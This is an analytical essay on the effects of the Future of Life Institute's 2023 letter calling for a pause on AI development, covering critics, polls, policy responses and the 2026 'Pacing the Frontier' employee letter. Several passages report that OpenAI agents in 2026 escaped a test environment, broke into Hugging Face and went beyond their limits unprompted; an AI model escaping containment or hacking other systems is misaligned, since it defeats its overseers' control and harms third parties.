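Several critics thought that FLI had done damage by publishing the letter, whether or not any laboratory paused. This claim is easier to test than claims about a pause, because the letter was actually published. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier, could have caused much of what the critics blamed on FLI. The letter clearly embarrassed its backers in its first weeks. The evidence of lasting harm is weak, and experiments mostly contradict the claim that warnings about extinction make people care less about present problems.

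### Advertising for the companies

On the day the letter came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accused FLI of hype in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it attacks. FLI had supported its claim that AI was becoming human-competitive by citing OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4, a model then famous for its scores on the American bar and medical licensing exams. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful a model is in the real world. They argued that by repeating the claim as a warning, FLI portrayed AI companies as creators of "otherworldly tools".

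The editors of the journal Nature made a broader version of the argument in a 2023 editorial about doomsday talk in general, part of which appears on the website of the nonprofit AI Now Institute. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine pushed countries to compete for it, which encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulating AI companies.

Investment rose after the letter, but it had already been rising. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the rush of investment then made others worry about where AI was heading. The dates fit this explanation, since Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the letter, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users that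 month. FLI may have added some publicity, but ChatGPT was growing so fast that it hardly needed it, and nobody has measured how much the letter contributed.

The companies' behaviour is slightly better evidence for the critics. In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so they evidently did not think such warnings would hurt their business. The Columbia Journalism Review reported the suspicion that industry leaders were hyping the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. But that suspicion is about executives warning of their own products, and most people who signed FLI's letter had no AI products to sell.

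Narayanan and Kapoor also expected FLI's alarm about propaganda to give companies a further excuse to keep their models "locked down", making it harder for academics to look for security flaws. OpenAI had already withheld the details of GPT-4, partly to keep them from malicious users. The industry as a whole did not become more closed. Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, DeepSeek later did the same with models stronger than GPT-4, and OpenAI published two downloadable models of its own in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models closed, but they had done so before the letter. When OpenAI limited access to Astra in 2026, it was responding to the hacking ability it had found in tests of the model, not to a general fear of propaganda.

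### Attention drawn away from present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor accused FLI of choosing a speculative version of each danger over one that was already hurting people. FLI warned of propaganda, but they worried more about people trusting wrong answers. They gave the example of the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and then found errors in 41. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without paying, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT.

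The sharpest statement of this criticism came from people whose research FLI had cited. The first paper in the letter's footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), on the risks of ever larger language models. Its authors, among them Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR (2023) listed three harms that it said the letter ignored:

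- companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale
- an explosion of synthetic media, which spreads prejudice and pollutes the supply of information
- power concentrating in a few hands

Gebru and her co-authors traced FLI's priorities to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be among humanity's main concerns, and called it a dangerous ideology. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who imagine a mind behind the text may blame the machine and forget the company that built it. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products do. They wanted the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say in the rules.

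Another researcher FLI had cited, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change. Tegmark answered that citing a paper implied only that its authors endorsed the sentence citing it, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

DAIR's claim that the letter addressed none of these harms goes too far. FLI had asked for audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarking, which DAIR welcomed. But DAIR was right about the pause itself, which would have left every existing product on sale. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, voiced the resulting worry that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

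That worry assumes that concern about AI is limited, so more concern about one danger means less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this assumption on individuals. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

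One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

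The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some P values will be low by chance, so they adjusted for this. Researchers usually look for an adjusted value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
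|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
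| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven rows on immediate harm has a minus sign, while all seven would if existential headlines distracted people from those harms. That row comes from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction. Its participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whatever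 they had read.

Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines, not FLI's letter, and measured opinions right after people read them. A year of coverage might have a different effect. By 2024 the control group had also lived through that year, so the experiments could not detect any distraction from 2023 that had already affected everyone's answers. Still, it would be odd if the coverage had badly distracted the public and yet left it more worried about the immediate harms.

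The experiments also cannot show what happened inside governments, newsrooms and foundations, where time and money really are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's results with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms out of view. It concludes that the effect on funding and regulators remains an open question. The British summit at Bletchley in November 2023 did concentrate on the most advanced models, but by then the extinction statement had come out and ChatGPT had been famous for nearly a year. Nobody has found a way to isolate the letter's influence on the summit's focus.

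Many signatories were also receptive to the critics' concern. They had told Struckman and Kupiec about worries much closer to those on DAIR's list than to extinction.

### Fake names and lost credibility

The list of signatories was unreliable from the start. Before FLI's embargo had lifted, Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top, which made it look as if Altman was asking his own company to pause. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that staff had tightened their checks. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman's name then reappeared, alongside the rapper Ja Rule's. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust the list at all. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that others had signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann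 LeCun. FLI stopped displaying new names while it caught up on checking them.

Some of the real signatories were lukewarm. Emad Mostaque wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea, though he saw interesting things in the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, said the letter was imperfect but "the spirit is right". Press coverage was often harsh. Besides Vice's headline, The Star published *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023), and Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported the view that the signatories had missed the point.

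The more serious risk was that the letter would look like a false alarm. FLI had not predicted a disaster by any date, but a call to stop "immediately" implies that waiting is dangerous. Companies then released one model after another above GPT-4's level without a catastrophe, which might have made the signatories look foolish. Sceptics were ready to say so. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that, within weeks of the extinction statement, the Washington Post described existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk".

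But the letter did not make such warnings disreputable. Meyer (2023) noted in Fortune that many leading figures who had not signed FLI's letter signed the extinction statement two months later. By then, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, were calling 2023 the year that extinction risk "went mainstream", though they thought it the wrong priority. It helped that the statement was only 22 words long and did not ask anyone to stop anything. FLI's letter had contained a long menu of interventions, and Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that including one in the statement would have diluted its message.

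By 2026, people inside the AI companies were giving similar warnings. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated resignations or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023. The largest was the July 2026 appeal for pacing, which followed the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment. More than 1,100 employees signed the appeal, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

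Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that the letter was about "sci-fi" dangers looks weaker after the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026. They had warned that criminals could hack AI assistants and use them to shut down systems, and that this required no leap in capability. But in the 2026 incidents the models went beyond their limits without being hijacked by an outsider, and they were far stronger than GPT-4. That is closer to the loss of control FLI had asked about, although on a tiny scale. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the models of 2023 could do nothing of the kind, and Amodei still thinks that slowing down then would have achieved little. FLI's warning has therefore held up better than the critics expected, but whether 2023 was the right time for a pause is still disputed.

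### A gift to Musk?

The letter could also have served companies that were behind OpenAI. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (30 March 2023), Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, argued that a ban on training anything beyond GPT-4 would freeze OpenAI's position while other companies improved. He noted that many of those companies were listed beside the signatories' names.

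When the letter came out, few people knew that Elon Musk had already founded xAI. OpenAI raised this in April 2025, in its answer to Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had "noisily supported" the moratorium days after secretly incorporating a competitor, and that the pause would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else caught up, "most notably Musk". It also alleged that a few weeks later his lawyer demanded its confidential documents without mentioning xAI. These are one side's claims in a bitter lawsuit, though the order of events is not in doubt.

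At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. (Their report says he signed shortly before he incorporated the company, but he incorporated it first.) Savitt implied throughout that Musk's safety concerns sharpened whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks, Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about OpenAI's structure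 and the verdict did not decide why Musk had signed.

Some evidence suggests that Musk's concern about AI was sincere. He gave FLI $10 million in 2015, months before he and Altman launched OpenAI, so his interest in the subject is older than the rivalry. Tegmark, who told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was using it to slow down a competitor. Musk may have been both frightened of AI and pleased by the prospect of OpenAI stopping.

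The letter did not help Musk catch up, because nobody paused. Even a real six-month pause would probably not have been enough. xAI's first Grok model, released in November 2023, scored below GPT-4 in the company's own tests. Google and Anthropic, whose chief executives had not signed the letter, were the first rivals to match GPT-4. At the trial, Musk conceded that xAI had a "very small market share", according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*.

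Musk's signature also harmed FLI by giving people a reason to discount everyone else's. Reuters called the letter a "Musk-backed campaign" in its headline and The Star called it "Elon Musk's AI letter", although Musk had not written it and Bengio and Russell, who also signed, had a better claim to expertise.

### An organised opposition

FLI's letter may also have provoked people to organise against any slowing of AI. An early sign came in July 2023, when BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter rejecting what it called the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". BCS mentioned the FLI letter and repeated its own view that a pause was "unrealistic and played into the hands of bad actors", as Fortune (2023) reported. The extinction statement had come out since FLI's letter, so BCS was responding to more than FLI.

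The best-known opponents called themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. They hold that technological progress and economic growth are good and that trying to slow them is dangerous. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos, and a few other anonymous Twitter users set out the movement's principles in mid-2022, before the letter and the release of ChatGPT. The movement became much more visible in 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen took up its language. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, argued that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths and likened those deaths to murder. The pause letter gave the accelerationists a clear target, but so did the extinction statement, President Biden's executive order and the attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Altman that November.

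The opposition became well funded later, mostly in response to bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for frontier models. Meta set up committees for state elections. Anthropic has since given $20 million to a group on the other side.

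Someone could still argue that the letter led to the bills and the bills led to the money. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* supports the first step in general terms, arguing that extremely negative descriptions of AI can push policymakers towards strict rules that chill useful innovation. Nature feared almost the reverse, that doomsday talk would weaken the case for regulation, and the same rhetoric cannot have had both effects overall. The technopanic paper's account of rising alarm starts in June 2022, nine months before the letter, with the Google engineer who believed that a chatbot had become sentient.

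AI companies facing new laws in dozens of states would very probably have spent heavily on politics even without FLI. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a committee that cryptocurrency companies had funded to fight unfriendly politicians, and Andreessen Horowitz was a major donor to both. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, although no prominent letter had called for it to pause.

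## Did the letter change the public and political debate?

Lawmakers quickly took notice of FLI's letter. Members of the European Parliament agreed with part of it within three weeks, and US senators questioned Sam Altman about it in May 2023. Its effect on the policies governments adopted later that year is much harder to show, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other warnings also put pressure on governments to act. The first polls on a pause found that most Americans favoured one, which suggests that FLI uncovered an existing opinion more than it created one.

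### What supporters hoped to change

FLI had hoped to build political will for regulation, and several signatories told Struckman and Kupiec that they mainly wanted to draw attention to the risks. Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he believed people already had a "huge amount of pent up anxiety" about AI but kept it to themselves for fear of ridicule. If he was right, FLI only had to show worried people that well-known scientists were worried too, without having to persuade anybody that AI was dangerous.

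Tegmark later thought the letter had succeeded beyond his expectations. He credited it with prompting Senate hearings, making politicians suddenly comfortable asking about the risks, and leading people outside the industry to object to "tech bros" deciding the future. He also said opinion polls had changed since the letter, citing a recent one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. In a Guardian interview reported by The Decoder, he called the letter a success because the dangers of AI had become a mainstream subject.

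Tegmark had led the campaign, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but the hearings and the polls are a matter of record.

### Who responded to the letter in 2023

On 30 March, the day after FLI published the letter, the UN agency UNESCO referred to it when urging governments to implement the AI ethics principles its members had adopted in 2021. That day, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's claim in TIME that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite halt, and people in the room laughed.

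The clearest political response came on 17 April, when 12 members of the European Parliament working on the EU AI Act published their own open letter. They disagreed with FLI's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They asked President Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to call a global summit, but did not support a pause. The Commission had proposed the Act two years earlier, so FLI's letter did not prompt it. At most, the letter helped lawmakers who already wanted the Act to cover models like GPT-4.

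Tegmark's claim about the Senate is partly right. Senate and House committees had held hearings on AI on 8 March, three weeks before the letter, so FLI did not start them. But at the best-known hearing, held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, senators asked the witnesses about a moratorium. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he had taken it more in spirit than literally, and cared most about holding back wide release until developers could show that a system was safe. Altman said the letter framed the problem wrongly. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass, and wondered what would happen after the six months.

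Altman said twice that spring that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, in April and again at this hearing, both times in response to the letter. OpenAI had no obligation to disclose what it was training and might not have done so without FLI's campaign. That July, Bengio and Russell, the two most eminent AI researchers to sign, testified before the same subcommittee alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

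The later policy responses are harder to trace to FLI.

- **The extinction statement (30 May).** The Center for AI Safety's statement may have owed something to the letter's publicity, but it made no request for a pause.
- **The White House commitments (21 July).** Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration to test models before release, protect their weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Outside testing and watermarking were on FLI's list too, but the companies accepted no limit on training.
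- **The executive order (30 October).** Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and to report large computing clusters. This came close to the tracking FLI had asked for, although a company that reported a run could go ahead with it.
- **The Bletchley summit (1 and 2 November).** In their joint declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

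The most striking change was in the British government's position. On 29 March, the day FLI published its letter, ministers released a white paper that proposed no new AI law or regulator. Seven months later they hosted a summit on catastrophic risk. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, shortly before he announced the summit. FLI may have helped to make the subject respectable, but a personal warning from the people building the technology explains the change at least as well.

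Biden's reasons were mixed as well. Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that demonstrations of fake images and cloned voices had alarmed Biden, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain had added to his concern.

### Separating the letter from everything else

Geoffrey Hinton's warnings also caused alarm that spring, alongside the letter, ChatGPT and GPT-4. On 1 May, Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had not signed the letter, and told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise his employer while he worked there. He also disagreed with FLI's proposed pause, telling CNN that stopping in America would not stop China. People who became worried about AI that spring could therefore have had several reasons.

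Dated evidence could partly separate the effects of the letter, Hinton's announcement and the extinction statement. Hinton's announcement came 33 days after the letter, and the extinction statement came 29 days after that. One test would be to count the newspaper articles about dangers from AI published each day. If the count jumped after 29 March and stayed high through April, the letter would be the most likely cause. If it fell back by mid-April and rose for good in May, Hinton and the extinction statement would deserve more of the credit. A count of articles about ChatGPT that did not mention danger would serve as a comparison, since it should reflect general excitement about chatbots.

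The letter's effect on debate would not be hard to study, because newspaper archives and parliamentary records are searchable by date. Google's data on the relative popularity of search terms would also show whether people looked up "AI pause" for a week or for months. But a spike in searches would only prove that the letter got attention. Connecting it to a law would require drafts, minutes or testimony in which officials referred to it. The European lawmakers' letter and the May hearing are evidence of that kind, and both led to discussion of the pause letter without winning support for a pause.

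The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned, about the same as a year earlier. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and it stayed at around half in the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Pew's figures can't be used to separate the letter's effect from those of other events, because the nearly eight months between the December and August surveys also included ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4's release, Hinton's departure, the extinction statement and the first hearings.

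Some of the public's worry about AI predated the letter. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, reported a Monmouth University poll from February 2023, the month before the letter. It found that 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015. The same share wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A majority therefore already supported almost exactly what Tegmark called for six months after the letter.

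Experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's can at least show that warnings about extinction make people rate the danger higher. The letter reached far more people than such experiments do, but few read it closely and most also heard from its critics.

### What polls found about a pause

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults on 3 April, five days after FLI published the letter. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

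YouGov's first poll told respondents about people who wanted a pause but not about those who opposed one, which probably helped the letter's side. Within two weeks, YouGov tested this wording by splitting a new sample into three groups, and found that it made little difference. Support was 58% among people given no background, 61% among those told only about the letter's supporters, and 60% among those told about both sides. The same supporters-only question had drawn 69% in the first poll, so how or when YouGov ran the polls mattered more than what it told people.

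A six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development is also vaguer than FLI's request. Someone who disliked AI-generated images could support it without having an opinion about training runs.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) collects results from other pollsters. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave people arguments from both sides and found 51% for and 25% against a pause on AI research. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants a cautious approach to AI, found 49% for and 25% against "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". One YouGov poll found 80% support for a six-month pause, but the shares for its four answers add up to 99%, so it evidently had no option for undecided people.

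Later polls asked about a pause that would last until a condition was met, rather than for six months. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), a survey of 1,509 adults, 67% favoured pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". In its own survey that autumn, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe.

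A June 2026 poll came closest to FLI's "more powerful than GPT-4" threshold, updated to that year's models. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about making it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than those in existence, until research had proved that they would be safe. Voters chose between this ban and an alternative, and support for the ban depended heavily on which alternative they were offered.

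| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | For, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Six-month pause, after mention of the signatories | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Six-month pause, no background | 58% | 23% | 72% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pause on AI research, after both sides' arguments | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced research | 49% | 25% | 66% |
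| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% | 80% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 24% |

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concluded that voters want binding rules and turn to a ban only when they have no other way to get them. This also applies to the earlier polls, which all offered a pause or nothing in particular, whereas FLI's letter had proposed a pause together with new regulators, audits and liability rules. Many people who told pollsters that they supported a pause may have wanted only the rules.

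A similar pattern appeared in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted AI stopped completely. Respondents wanted companies to slow down, but they also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China.

These polls offer little support for Tegmark's claim that opinion polls had changed after the letter. Support for a pause peaked within a week of the letter, too early for FLI to have persuaded many people. In later polls that offered no third choice, support mostly stayed between half and two-thirds. Nobody seems to have polled Americans about a pause before the letter, because hardly anyone was proposing one, so FLI did at least prompt pollsters to ask about it.

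Fear of extinction has not changed either. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Three years later, the figure was 45% among 1,099 adults (YouGov, 2026), well within the margin of error. That survey ended in early April, before the break-ins became public, but it followed three years of far stronger models and constant news coverage. If those did not change the number, one open letter is unlikely to have changed it much.

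The public also ranked AI low among its concerns. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans in 2023 called it the country's most important problem, and people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. A politician could therefore agree with the majority about a pause without acting on it and lose very few votes.

### The turn in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that aimed to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. That February, France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told other governments there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, and within days Britain renamed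 its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, which they also called a "moratorium". Its main beneficiaries would have been the companies that FLI had wanted to stop. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The policies of 2023 therefore depended on who was in office. The Verasight poll from that summer showed that American opinion had barely changed since 2023, but voters had not forced politicians to act on it. The European Union's AI Act survived because it was a law that no new president could cancel with a signature.

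By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was holding back frontier models, though it did not call this a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials had acted on what they believed these particular models could do, and had published few rules about when they would intervene. GPT-4's abilities would not have given officials in 2023 the same grounds to act, which is one reason to doubt that the letter did much to bring about the later restrictions.

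### *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures by early August. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed the letter.

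*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the letter. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

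| | FLI's letter, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Academics, entrepreneurs and the public; no head of a leading laboratory | Employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive |
| Addressed to | All AI laboratories, with governments as a fallback | The US government |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Support work on the means to slow development |
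| Timing | Immediately, for at least six months | No date |
| Checking compliance | The pause should be verifiable, but no method given | Developing the means is the request itself |
| Danger | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control of civilisation | AI research that speeds up beyond human control |

The biggest difference is the order of events. FLI wanted companies to stop first and help set up the tracking of large computing clusters during the pause. The employees wanted governments to work out how to slow development before anyone had to slow down. This answers the objection Gates, Ng and others had raised in 2023, that nobody could make the pause happen, but it gives up any immediate restraint, since a company could support the whole letter and still start a larger training run immediately.

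OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, but it named no date. Three years earlier, in 2023, FLI had quoted back to the company a similar undated "at some point" remark about limiting compute.

Mowshowitz thought the wording was one reason the letter attracted so many signatures. The organisers used "pacing", avoided "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and distinguished preparing to act from acting. One OpenAI employee who signed called it the first letter of its kind that they found "meaningfully reasonable", but said they did not favour stopping. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that governments might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan before joining OpenAI, did not know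 whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, who had signed FLI's letter, called the 2026 letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but too soft. Soares disliked its opening sentence about the benefits of AI, and said officials would close a bridge immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. He also noted that "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of secure environments and hack other companies, or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less senior signatories. FLI's 2023 letter had asked openly about nonhuman minds that might replace people, and no head of a leading laboratory had signed it.

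The employees who signed were still a small minority at their companies. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* mostly gave recent reasons for signing, which weakens the case for treating it as a delayed success for FLI. Anthropic cited its own research from June on AI systems that improve themselves, and others mentioned the Hugging Face break-in. Altman, who had criticised FLI's letter three years earlier, said on a podcast after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). FLI had made slowing down a familiar idea, and perhaps an easier one to return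 to, but it had also tied the idea to the word "pause", which the industry's own staff preferred not to use.

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, according to two polls. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said so and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said too fast and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". These results are hard to compare with the 2023 polls, in which the share who wanted to slow AI down ranged from 33% to 72%, depending on the pollster and the answer choices.

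AI had at least become a larger part of electoral politics, though often through local fights over data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Trump continued to oppose a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it. In the October poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, but few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

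## How far did the movement to pause AI grow?

Within two months, activists had turned FLI's request into a street campaign. PauseAI, the best-known group, began with a handful of protesters in Brussels. By 2026 it had paid staff, and it had supporters in more than 15 countries. It had also held marches of several hundred people in London and persuaded 63 British politicians to sign an open letter. But it remained tiny for a political movement, and no government adopted the pause it demanded.

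### Would campaigning help or hurt?

Holly Elmore, who had come to AI from animal welfare, argued for protest in the forum debate of September 2023. She said nearly everyone worried about AI had chosen the "inside game" of working at AI companies, doing technical research or quietly advising governments. She wanted some of them to play an "outside game", pressuring companies and politicians through protests, letters and calls.

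She expected this to make it safer for politicians to support a pause, since they would be hearing from worried voters. She also expected companies to take voluntary safety measures to protect their image, as meat producers had done when animal welfare groups campaigned against them. And she thought a demand to stop everything would make audits or licences look moderate. She considered "pause" the best slogan because anyone could understand it, and because it left companies to prove that their products were safe. She meant a worldwide moratorium with no end date, which went far beyond the six months FLI had called for.

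Elmore thought the biggest danger was that the issue would become partisan. If Donald Trump took up the slogan, she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. Since April, other people had told her they feared protest would discredit everyone working on AI safety. AI companies might stop cooperating with safety researchers, and inexperienced campaigners might spoil relationships in Washington. Another contributor expected public pressure to make the companies work on their image instead of their behavior.

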